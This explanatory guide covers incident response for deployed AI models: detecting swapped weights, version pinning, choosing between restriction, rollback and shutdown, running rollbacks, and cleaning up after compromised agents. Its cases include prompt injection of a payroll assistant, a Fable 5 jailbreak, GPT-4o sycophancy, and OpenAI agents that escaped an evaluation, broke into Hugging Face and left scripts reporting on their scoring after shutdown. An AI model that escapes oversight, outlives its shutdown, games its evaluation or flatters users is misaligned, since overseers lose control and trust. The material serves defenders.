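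The main simulations used 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and an average of 10 answers to each. The altered models either carried a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies generated text) or stored their weights at lower precision, which saves money. The test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected the typical alteration in about three-quarters of trials. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest reduction in precision, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It always detected when an unrelated model had been substituted, but detected swaps between some closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

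Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, then tested it on the unrelated Wikipedia extracts. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Further training therefore tends to affect a model's answers on subjects well outside the training data, although an attacker who tampered with a model through a smaller, more careful edit might avoid detection.

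In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (each a specific model offered by a specific company) across nine providers and four Llama models, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. At the 5% error rate used in the simulations, the test would wrongly flag one or two of 31 faithful endpoints, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the eleven. Some endpoints were further from the published weights than a completely different model would have been. The test cannot show whether a provider had saved money, added a watermark or made a software mistake.

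*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It covered eight model configurations from three services and also used LLMmap, a tool that tries to identify a model from its answers. The results of the two methods broadly agreed. For example, both indicated that the models one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed from the official ones. According to the study, passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test compares only the answers it samples. It would miss a backdoor if none of the prompts contained the trigger.

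Customers of a closed model have no published weights to use as a reference, so Gao and colleagues suggest using earlier answers from the same API, which must be collected before an incident. Their standard test uses 250 answers, few enough to save with every release record. Comparing these with fresh answers after an incident can show that the service has changed, but not whether the cause is new weights, a routing fault or a different system prompt. The method needs only ordinary text, which is useful because OpenAI does not let customers of GPT-6 Astra see token probabilities or set the sampling temperature.

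### What keeping an old version costs

Storing an earlier version of a model is cheap. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Keeping that version ready to take over the whole service is expensive, because the operator may have to reserve a second set of processors that sits idle most days. It is cheaper to run the earlier version on a small share of traffic and add servers when needed. Doing so also confirms that the version still works with the current tools and data, but a full switch takes longer.

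Providers face the same expense, and Anthropic says it retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests to the old version fail. Claude Haiku 3 got exactly 60 days, from notice on 19 February 2026 to retirement on 20 April. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. It gave six months' notice for the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5. For its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, however, it lists a notice date of 14 October 2026 and a shutdown date of 14 January 2027, only three months later. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* uses one of these snapshots, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, as its example of a version to pin.

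An operator needs to watch the shutdown date of its fallback version as well as that of the version it is running. The fallback is older, so it will usually be shut down first, and the operator may not notice until it tries to roll back. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, which makes an automatic warning easy to set up.

Pinning a version also preserves its flaws. If researchers find a way past a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it in the next release, customers who stay on the old version remain exposed. The serving software listed in a release record can have the same problem, since an old container image may contain vulnerabilities that attackers already know how to exploit. Each pin therefore needs a named owner and a review date, and a version with a serious flaw should come off the list of possible fallbacks.

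The longer a team stays pinned to one model version, the harder it becomes to switch. tianpan.co's *The Ship-and-Pin Trap* (2026) argues that every prompt tuned to a particular model relies on assumptions about how that model behaves, such as how literally it follows formatting rules. These assumptions accumulate unnoticed while the outputs remain stable. A team that has not changed models for a year may have to test all of them at once, shortly before the model is retired or during an incident.

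### When the provider withdraws the pinned version

A customer with enough notice can test the replacement while both versions are available. OpenAI recommends sending representative requests to each and comparing outputs, speed and cost before switching. The customer should save the old model's answers during these tests, because that model cannot produce more after the shutdown. A customer that switches also needs a new fallback, because the old version will soon be unavailable.

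Customers who need a model after its shutdown date may be able to buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI, but only in some cases and by arrangement with its sales team. Anthropic's models may stay available longer on platforms it doesn't operate, because its retirement dates don't apply there. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to offer past models again some day, but this doesn't help customers whose requests are already failing.

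Fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, are harder to replace. OpenAI shuts them down together with the model they are based on. From 6 January 2027, it will also stop existing customers from creating new ones through its self-service platform. A company with a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 will then be unable to use the platform to repeat the training on a newer OpenAI model. It can try to get similar behaviour with a longer prompt or, if it has kept its training examples, by fine-tuning an openly released model.

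Customers may get the least notice of a model's withdrawal after a security incident, because OpenAI's minimum notice periods do not apply when safety or compliance concerns require faster action. Extending access to the old version would also be a mistake if the provider is withdrawing it because it is unsafe. A customer can prepare by choosing an alternative and testing it with its own prompts and tools. Ideally, the alternative comes from another provider or is an open model whose files the customer holds. A customer without an alternative may have to switch off the features that depend on the model until it has tested a replacement.

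## Deciding whether to restrict, roll back or shut down

After a security incident, an operator can restrict what the current version of the model does, roll back to an earlier version if one is ready, or take the service offline. It often has to choose within an hour and before anyone knows the cause. The operator risks letting the harm continue if it does too little, and cutting off customers who had nothing to do with the incident if it does too much.

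### The available responses

O'Brien and colleagues list four kinds of restriction: on who may use a model, how often, what it can do, and what they may use it for. A developer might ban some accounts, cap the number of prompts per hour, filter outputs, or stop the model from calling outside tools. Their fifth category is shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing a model from the market to cutting the power to its servers or destroying the model.

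O'Brien and colleagues do not list rollback as a separate category. It falls between restriction and shutdown, because the service keeps running but customers get a different version. The researchers note that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem. The best first response depends on the kind of incident.

| Incident | Usual first response | When to shut down instead |
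|---|---|---|
| Altered model files | Roll back to a copy that passes the signature check | No such copy exists, or the intruder can still change files |
| Poisoned training data | Forbid high-stakes uses, and roll back only to a version trained without the bad examples | Nobody can tell which versions learned from them |
| Stolen weights | Revoke the credentials and block the route the thief used | The thief is still copying files and staff have no other way to stop it |
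| Misuse by users | Ban accounts, lower usage limits or filter outputs | Staff cannot tell attackers from other customers, and the possible harm is severe |
| Unauthorised actions by an agent | Revoke the agent's tools and credentials | The agent can get around the restriction |
| Faulty update | Roll back the part that changed | The update is harmful and the earlier version no longer works |

Operators can combine these responses, for example by keeping a service open to approved customers while removing its tools for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a partial restriction would fail. Attackers use a rival company's leaked model to write prompts that defeat a developer's filters faster than its staff can repair them. The developer considers keeping access for approved customers, but realises the attackers could break into those customers' accounts,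 so it withdraws the model completely.

Their framework dates from 2023, before companies widely deployed agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is a newer guide for security teams, with playbooks for particular incidents such as poisoned training data. The coalition's summary of it, *Defending AI Systems* (2025), distinguishes levels of autonomy, from agents that act only under human direction, to agents that ask for approval before critical decisions, to agents that need no supervision. Based on these levels, an operator could make an agent ask a person before every action that changes something, which is a milder restriction than removing its tools.

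### The first hours

Suppose a clerk finds that an AI payroll assistant changed three employees' bank details overnight. The cause could be a faulty release, altered weights or an instruction planted in a document.

Staff first preserve evidence by copying the logs, the current release record, and the memory and disk of the affected server. They disconnect the server from the network but leave it switched on, because cutting the power erases its memory. If the assistant is still changing records, they should revoke its write access before collecting evidence, since this takes seconds and destroys little evidence.

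Much of the evidence is in places security teams don't usually look. *Incident Response*, a practitioner's guide to the field, lists system prompts, snapshots of the search index, records of document searches and traces of tool use. These records also have to be kept long enough for investigators to use them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and concedes that this policy hurts it with customers. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, have proposed that participating companies keep detailed records of incidents involving agents.

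Next, staff stop automatic deployments, prompt edits and updates to the search index, since any of these could overwrite evidence or change the assistant's behaviour during the investigation. Then they revoke any remaining permissions that let the assistant change records. They should do this in the database itself, because the model may not follow a prompt instruction to leave records unchanged. The assistant can still answer questions with read-only access.

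Staff can now assess which records the assistant changed, in which sessions, under which versions, and since when. The start date matters most for a rollback. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a company that discovers an attacker has been manipulating its AI assistant through planted instructions for three weeks. A release from last Tuesday can't have caused that, and staff can't treat a version from two weeks ago as the last trusted one, because the attack had already begun. Microsoft suggests looking for jumps in user complaints, shifts in classifier scores and changed behaviour after an update, but warns that many organisations do not yet collect these signals.

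Someone also needs the authority to choose, preferably someone the company named before the incident. O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving the whole process one owner, such as a security operations centre, a team that usually works around the clock. Unclear authority caused problems for OpenAI in 2026, when on-call staff looked into suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June and advised that the evaluation need not stop. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, coordinate notice to affected parties and approve a restart. It also plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, because an agent's behaviour may not look like a security or safety incident.

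In the payroll case, the person in charge might roll back the system prompt if the changes began just after someone edited it. If they began when a new document entered the index, removing that document makes more sense. If the evidence supports neither explanation, the assistant can stay read-only while the investigation continues, although legal reporting deadlines may already be running.

### What a hasty rollback destroys

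An engineer might instead have redeployed last week's version at 9:05. On many systems this deletes the running containers and starts new ones, which erases the contents of memory and any scripts the assistant wrote to its local disk. If the old weights have the same filenames, they overwrite what may be the only copy of the altered weights. Restoring an earlier search index removes the planted document, and clearing the assistant's stored memory removes an instruction hidden there.

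After a rollback, the bank details might stop changing, but the team wouldn't know why. The rollback might have replaced the faulty part, or the attacker might be waiting. Rerunning last night's request may not reveal the cause, because the documents the assistant read may no longer exist. Without knowing the cause, the team can't judge whether last week's version has the same fault.

Operators can avoid most of this loss of evidence by starting the earlier version on separate servers, moving traffic to it, and keeping the suspect servers isolated. OpenAI did something similar on 5 July 2026, after finding that its agents had taken over its internal Artifactory service. It took the compromised deployment offline, preserved that deployment's storage, and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. Of the forms of shutdown that O'Brien and colleagues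 describe, cutting the power and destroying the model do the most damage to evidence, so staff should copy the evidence first.

### When to pause on an uncertain alert

Most alerts are uncertain. The operator needs to compare the harm of running the service for another hour with the cost of pausing it. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the harm per hour if it is, and C the cost of an hour's outage. Continuing has an expected cost of p × H. Pausing costs C whether the alert is real or not. Pausing is therefore cheaper when:

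p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

In a hypothetical case where an hour's outage costs $200,000 and an hour's harm costs $5 million, the operator should pause the service if the chance that the alert is real is above 4%. At 10%, the expected harm is $500,000, so the operator should pause. At 2%, it is $100,000, so the operator should keep the service running.

A good restriction changes this calculation. Suppose that making the service read-only costs $20,000 an hour and prevents 80% of the harm. This is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.5% ($20,000 divided by $4 million). A full pause costs another $180,000 and prevents the remaining $1 million of harm, so it is worthwhile only when p is above 18%. An operator that has prepared such a restriction can act on much weaker alerts and will need a full outage less often.

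The rule works best for harm that builds up steadily and can be valued in money. Theft of weights happens once and the operator can't reverse it, whereas an unnecessary outage usually ends when the operator switches the service back on. Suppose a real intruder has a 20% chance of copying the weights in the next hour, and the operator values this loss at $500 million. The expected harm is $100 million an hour, and the threshold for pausing falls from 4% to 0.2%. Small changes in either guess would move the threshold again.

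The operator may leave other harms out of the calculation. If $4 million of the $5 million falls on other people and the operator counts only its own losses, it will arrive at a threshold of 20%. It also can't put a credible hourly figure on a small chance of many deaths, and nor can anyone else. Such harms can also weigh against pausing. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could cause deaths in some industries, so they want developers to arrange fallbacks for safety-critical customers in advance.

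The probability is also a guess. In the first few minutes, staff can rarely tell whether an alert has a 2% or a 10% chance of being real, yet the rule leads to opposite decisions in those two cases.

OpenAI's August 2026 plan replaces this estimate with a time limit. Automated monitors examine its models' written reasoning and tool use during training and evaluation, and page staff about the most serious alerts. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company separately aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so an hour could pass before a pause. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

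OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made this judgement after studying the incident. The 30-minute rule applies to internal research, where a false alarm mostly delays an experiment. On a public service, a false alarm would be far more disruptive, and anyone who could trigger alerts that take more than half an hour to rule out could force an outage.

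### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic completely withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, three days after releasing them. On 12 June, it received an order from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

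The government had ordered a restriction on certain users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this became a shutdown because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. Cloud platforms also had to cut off access, and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves an Amazon notice revoking it for all users in all regions. The shutdown also affected services built on Anthropic's. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that the web-hosting company Netlify reported failing requests about 11 hours after the order. Netlify marked the incident as resolved on 15 June, although Anthropic had not restored the model.

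Commerce allowed Mythos 5 to return first, dropping the licence requirement on 26 June for organisations on an approved list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, about 19 days after the order. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

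Customers could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime, but some say that this was not enough. Legion LegalTech, a US company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to overturn the order, alleging that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Business Today, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department*, 2026). Axios reports that losing access to Fable 5 also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. When the model came back, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage limits on it until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits. This was a shorter period than Anthropic had first offered (TweakTown, *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days*).

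The government said little in public about its reasons. Fortune (2026) attributes the order to fears that users could get around the models' safeguards, and quotes a Commerce spokesman who said the department had worked to safeguard security while keeping America ahead in AI. The fear had some basis, since Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better at such work than all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass that gave the public those abilities could have caused irreversible damage, whereas the government could lift a suspension.

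Anthropic denied that this bypass did so. It tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also argued that withdrawing models over a narrow bypass would halt new releases across the industry, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. The tests are good evidence that this bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They don't rule out a more dangerous bypass, and Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

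Critics also questioned the government's process and legal authority. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives two reasons to doubt that Commerce had the authority to issue the order: the rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, and someone who sends prompts to a model never receives the technology itself. Jeffrey Kessler, head of Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

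Anthropic eventually adopted a narrower restriction by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless coding work. It could have dealt with the bypass without a withdrawal, but it was not available on 12 June and would not have satisfied an order based on nationality.

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying safeguards as soon as it has confirmed the severity.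 The proposal does not set a score at which a developer should withdraw a model.

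## Carrying out a rollback across a live service

Once an operator decides to roll back, it has to replace the running version on every server while customers keep using the service. Staff choose an earlier version, check it, try it on a small share of traffic and then extend it to the rest. After that, they deal with the sessions, caches and stray servers that can keep the withdrawn version in use.

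### Choosing a version that still works

Suppose the payroll company finds that its assistant's unauthorised changes began after a release on 3 November. Staff look in the release record for the last trusted version. tianpan.co's *The AI Rollback Ritual* warns that the chosen version may already contain the fault, or that a different setting may be causing it. Staff then check the version's signature and digests and confirm that its publisher has not withdrawn it.

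The next step is to check whether the old version works with today's data. According to *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change in how software stores or sends data. For example, if a new release starts compressing data before saving it, the previous release cannot read anything saved since. The payroll assistant might have this problem with its notes about employees, and its document search could fail too. Many search indexes store each document as a list of numbers computed by a separate model, and numbers from different models are not comparable. If the November release changed that model, the October search software will only work with the October index.

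A mismatch between a model and its prompt is harder to notice because it produces no error message. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each model release because every model behaves slightly differently. In April 2026, it withdrew a 100-word limit that was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy but also lowered the older Opus 4.6's score. Anthropic has since told its developers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they are meant for. An operator restoring old weights should normally also restore the prompt tested with them.

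Singh's *Inference-layer decision trace logging and coordinated multi-component rollback for AI Incident Response* proposes treating the whole rollback as one operation. A single identifier selects matching versions of the weights, the settings used to run them, the services they depend on and the safety policy, along with a reference to the training data. The system checks that these are compatible before restoring anything. This avoids untested combinations but brings back the old safety policy, which may lack protections added since.

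Operators can prevent many data problems by splitting a risky change into two releases. The first can read both the old and new formats but still writes the old one. The second starts writing the new format. If the second release fails, the operator can go back to the first, which can read data in either format. The operator can't safely go back any further, so AWS usually waits a few days between the two releases to be sure it won't need to undo the first.

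Practising rollbacks regularly reveals obstacles that planning misses. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, advises Google's cloud customers to roll back on purpose, while the current release is healthy, if they haven't done so for a few weeks. If the rollback fails, the team can return to the current release and find out why. AWS tests rollback before release, in an environment with several servers. An earlier test environment had only one server per service, so the old and new versions never ran side by side, and faults caused by running both went unnoticed until production.

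### Moving traffic to the earlier version

*The AI Rollback Ritual* suggests running the restored version on about 500 saved test cases and comparing the scores with those from when the service was healthy. If they match, the operator sends 10% of traffic to the restored version for 30 minutes before moving the rest. These figures come from a practitioner's blog and are only a starting point. Brooker (2022) notes that a gradual deployment limits how many customers a fault reaches, provided that the operator waits long enough between steps and checks for problems, but does not make the fault less likely.

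The rarer the fault, the longer an operator needs to test the restored version on part of the traffic. Suppose a faulty version produces 20 harmful outputs an hour across the whole service. If the restored version had the same fault and received 10% of traffic, it would produce an average of one harmful output in 30 minutes. If these outputs occur independently, there is about a 37% chance of seeing none in that time. Half an hour without problems is therefore good evidence against crashes and unreadable data, which affect many requests, but weak evidence against rare harm. Meanwhile, customers still on the faulty version would receive about nine more harmful outputs, unless the operator had already restricted it.

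The operator can then replace the remaining servers in groups. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes fast rollbacks that put the previous code back on 33% of the servers. Alternatively, an operator can keep two complete environments and switch traffic from one to the other, which is quicker but costs more.

When servers switch versions in groups, both versions run at once and may interfere with each other. In one of AWS's examples, a new version sends its "still running" signal every ten seconds instead of every five. Servers on the old version treat the longer gap as a failure and close the connection. In an AI service, a customer's successive messages might also reach different versions, so the routing software should keep each conversation on one version during the change.

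A rollback has to cover every region and cloud partner. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and its own platform, on three families of processor that each need their own optimisations. A rollback on one platform may not take effect on another, and a partner may have to carry out its part on its own schedule. The operator therefore needs a list of every place the model runs and a named person to confirm the rollback at each one.

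### Sessions, caches and stray servers

A fault can persist in long sessions after the servers have changed. Anthropic's 2026 memory bug, for example, affected a session for as long as its process ran. The fix came in a new version of Claude Code, so people with an old session open presumably had to update and restart to get it.

After a rollback, the restored model may repeat the faulty version's behavior in conversations already under way, because it reads the earlier replies as part of the history. Staff should save customers' unfinished work and then end old sessions where they can. For assistants with memory, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends taking forensic copies, then resetting the memory and purging the conversation history.

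Caches, which store data for reuse, can also keep a withdrawn version in use after a rollback. A service that stores complete answers to common questions may keep returning a harmful answer from that version without running any model. Servers often keep model weights on a local disk so that they can restart quickly, and a restarted server may load the withdrawn version from there. Staff need to clear both kinds of cache. They must also change the settings for servers that the system adds automatically at busy times, or those servers may run the withdrawn version.

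A deployment tool may report success before every server has changed. AWS notes that many tools do so once a minimum number of servers have picked up the change and report that they are healthy. When AWS coordinated a change across its DynamoDB database service, it confirmed the change on every server. An operator of an AI model can compare the digest of the weights loaded on each server with the digest in the release record. If the operator logs the model version with each answer, as the Coalition for Secure AI advises, it can also search for answers the withdrawn version gave after the cut-off time. This search may miss a forgotten server that isn't sending its logs.

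### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Although this was a behavioural fault rather than a security breach, it is a useful example because OpenAI documented the rollback in two postmortems. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced the withdrawal and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave dates and technical details.

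| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

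OpenAI's tests before release mostly gave good results. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, which is unsurprising because it flattered them. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because it trusted the favourable numbers over the experts' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. It now plans to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good.

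The prompt change on Sunday night reduced the harm before the rollback was ready. OpenAI says it was meant to mitigate much of the harm quickly, but gives no figures for how well it worked. The company then spread the rollback over about a day to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Restoring the previous model worked here because the fault was in the weights, but it also meant giving up any improvements in the update.

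OpenAI found that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither postmortem mentions clearing memories saved while the faulty version was running.

### How much harm occurs before the rollback finishes

The faulty version in the earlier example produces 20 harmful outputs an hour. Suppose staff take 6 hours to detect the problem and 1 hour to decide on a rollback. The rollback then takes 4 hours, during which the rate falls steadily to zero, averaging 10 harmful outputs an hour.

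| Stage | Hours | Average harmful outputs per hour | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| Decision | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Rollout | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 11 | | 180 |

For an hourly rate r, the general formula is:

total harm = r × (detection time + decision time + half the rollout time)

Halving the detection time from 6 hours to 3 prevents 60 harmful outputs. Halving the rollout time from 4 hours to 2 prevents only 20, because the rollout is shorter than the detection period and harm falls as it proceeds. A team with limited money should therefore consider improving its monitoring first, unless detection is already quick. In the GPT-4o case, about three days passed between the start of the release and the interim prompt change, while the rollback itself took one day.

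An interim restriction can achieve as much as a faster rollout. If staff add a filter as soon as they detect the problem, and it stops half the harmful outputs, the model produces 30 of them during the decision and rollout stages instead of 60. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* recommends preparing measures like this, which work before anyone understands the fault, because the time needed to understand a fault is very hard to shorten.

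An operator who assumes that harm falls evenly to zero can overlook a serious omission. Suppose the operator misses one region that handles 5% of traffic, and that region continues to produce one harmful output an hour. If nobody notices for two weeks, it will produce another 336 harmful outputs, more than the entire original incident.

### Grok's offensive posts in July 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to users on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July the company updated code that handled requests before they reached the language model. The update accidentally restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone and context of a user's post. When the posts in a thread were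 extremist, Grok echoed them.

xAI identified the responsible lines through ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing how the answers change. It then deleted the old code and restructured the system. It had noticed the offensive replies on the morning of 8 July, but by its own count the update stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Grok therefore ran for at least three hours after staff knew that something was wrong. Pausing it first would have prevented some of the posts without any need to know which instruction was at fault.

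KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts was "independent of the underlying language model". If that is right, restoring earlier weights would not have fixed the problem, because the earlier model would have received the same instructions and the same extremist posts. It might have responded somewhat less offensively, but xAI would still have had to restore or repair the code that added the instructions.

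Outsiders have only the company's word for this. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a PolitiFact article published before xAI's explanation, Czopek (2025) concluded that Grok's training and the material it gathered had probably contributed as well. She also noted that xAI had publicly changed Grok's instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The two accounts are partly compatible, because training affects how readily a model follows a bad instruction. Running the earlier and current weights with each set of instructions on the same posts would have helped separate the two causes.

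Changing Grok's code or weights could not remove the posts it had already made. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI was taking them down as a separate task.

### Lost security fixes, missed regions and customers' own copies

Even a compatible earlier version may lack security fixes that the operator has made since. If October's payroll assistant used a database connector with a known vulnerability, restoring the complete October release would bring that vulnerability back. The company could keep the newer connector and restore only the weights and prompt, but it would have to test that combination before relying on it. A rollback can also remove safeguards. If Anthropic restored Fable 5's launch configuration, it would lose the classifier it later trained to block the reported bypass. Before a rollback, staff should list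 every security fix made since the old version and decide how to keep each one.

Missing a region is a particular risk when the fault looks different from place to place. Anthropic's fix for the 2025 routing fault took two weeks to reach Bedrock. The delay did limited damage because the fault was rare there, but total complaints could have fallen sharply while Bedrock still had the fault. Hilton suggests breaking down error rates by release version because a fault that affects few requests is easily lost in the overall figures. Operators can also break the rates down by region and partner.

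Providers can easily overlook customers who have pinned the withdrawn version. If a provider only points its alias back to the earlier model, customers who request the faulty snapshot by name still get it. The provider can block the snapshot, which makes those requests fail, or redirect them to another model, which breaks its promise that the name will always mean the same model. Blocking is more honest and clearly tells customers to act, although some will need a replacement immediately.

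The provider cannot roll back weights that customers run on their own servers. It can tell those customers to stop using them, publish the digests of the bad files and offer a sound version, but each customer has to make the change, and some will never see the notice. Digests also fail to identify copies that customers have fine-tuned, because any further training changes the digest. To find those copies, a customer needs a record of which model each one started from.

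### When to repair the current version instead

The alternative to a rollback is a forward fix, where engineers repair the current version and release the result. Hilton says Google generally rolls back first and investigates afterwards because engineers make mistakes when they write a repair under pressure. He has seen hurried fixes fail or make matters worse. Even a successful repair may expose another hidden fault, as Anthropic found when it removed an old workaround in August 2025.

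These arguments are even stronger for model weights. Further training takes time and can affect answers on unrelated subjects, so the retrained model needs a full set of tests. Quick forward fixes for AI services therefore usually change the prompt, a filter or the agent's permissions, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night before its GPT-4o rollback.

A forward fix is better than a rollback when no earlier version is trustworthy, or when the earlier version can't read current data or has a security hole more dangerous than the present fault. If staff have found the cause in a small, separate component, they may also be able to repair and test it sooner than they could restore the whole service.

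Anthropic's routing fault shows how a rollback and a fix can work together. Undoing the load-balancing change that had made the fault worse would probably have stopped most of the misrouting, but engineers had to correct the routing logic to eliminate the rest. Anthropic did not immediately connect the surge in complaints with the load-balancing change, so at first it had no reason to undo it.

Anthropic responded to the token-selection fault by rolling back first and repairing the code afterwards. It replaced the approximate method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact one, after discovering that the exact method no longer slowed the service as much as it once had. Engineers had time to discover this because most affected customers were already back on the earlier code.

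## Removing access, files and copies left after the model is stopped

A rollback changes which model answers new requests, but it does not undo what the previous model did. Suppose the payroll assistant used its write access to create a database login, schedule a nightly export of salary records and email an employee asking for new bank details. It also stored a note in its memory that finance had approved such requests. If the company restores October's version at noon, the export still runs at midnight because the scheduler doesn't need the model. The employee may answer the email, and October's version may read the note and act on it.

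OpenAI's agents left working code behind in July 2026, when they escaped an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. The evaluation shut each agent down once it submitted an answer, so some agents set up scripts to report on the scoring afterwards. After the agent that wrote it had stopped, one script sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scoring program.

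### An order for removal

Staff first copy whatever they are about to delete, as evidence. They can then work through the leftovers in roughly this order:

| Step | What to stop or remove | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running copies of the model, planted scripts and scheduled jobs | Compare every process and schedule with the release record, and look for unexplained network traffic |
| 2 | Passwords, tokens and keys that the model could read or create | Try each old credential, confirm that the service refuses it, and search the logs for later attempts |
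| 3 | Accounts, permissions and network routes that the model added | Compare with a list from before the incident, and find an owner for every difference |
| 4 | Altered files, plugins and cached packages | Rebuild from trusted copies and compare digests |
| 5 | Agent memory and messages to other agents | Search for the planted text, then test fresh sessions |
| 6 | Files and accounts on outside services | Ask the service's owner for confirmation and access logs |
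| 7 | Stored copies of the model, if the model itself is suspect | Compare storage with an inventory of checkpoints |

Staff should remove planted code before they change passwords, because a script still running on a server can read the new password as soon as someone installs it. They should therefore install new credentials only on servers they have rebuilt or checked.

Staff need to replace credentials before they delete accounts, because the credentials may include signing keys. Many services give each user who logs in a token signed with the service's own key, and accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone who has copied that key can make administrator tokens, so deleting accounts achieves little until staff replace the key. Tokens can also last a long time, and OpenAI says its agents obtained some on 9 July that were valid for a year. Disabling an account does not always cancel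 its tokens, so staff need to try the old token as well as check the account list.

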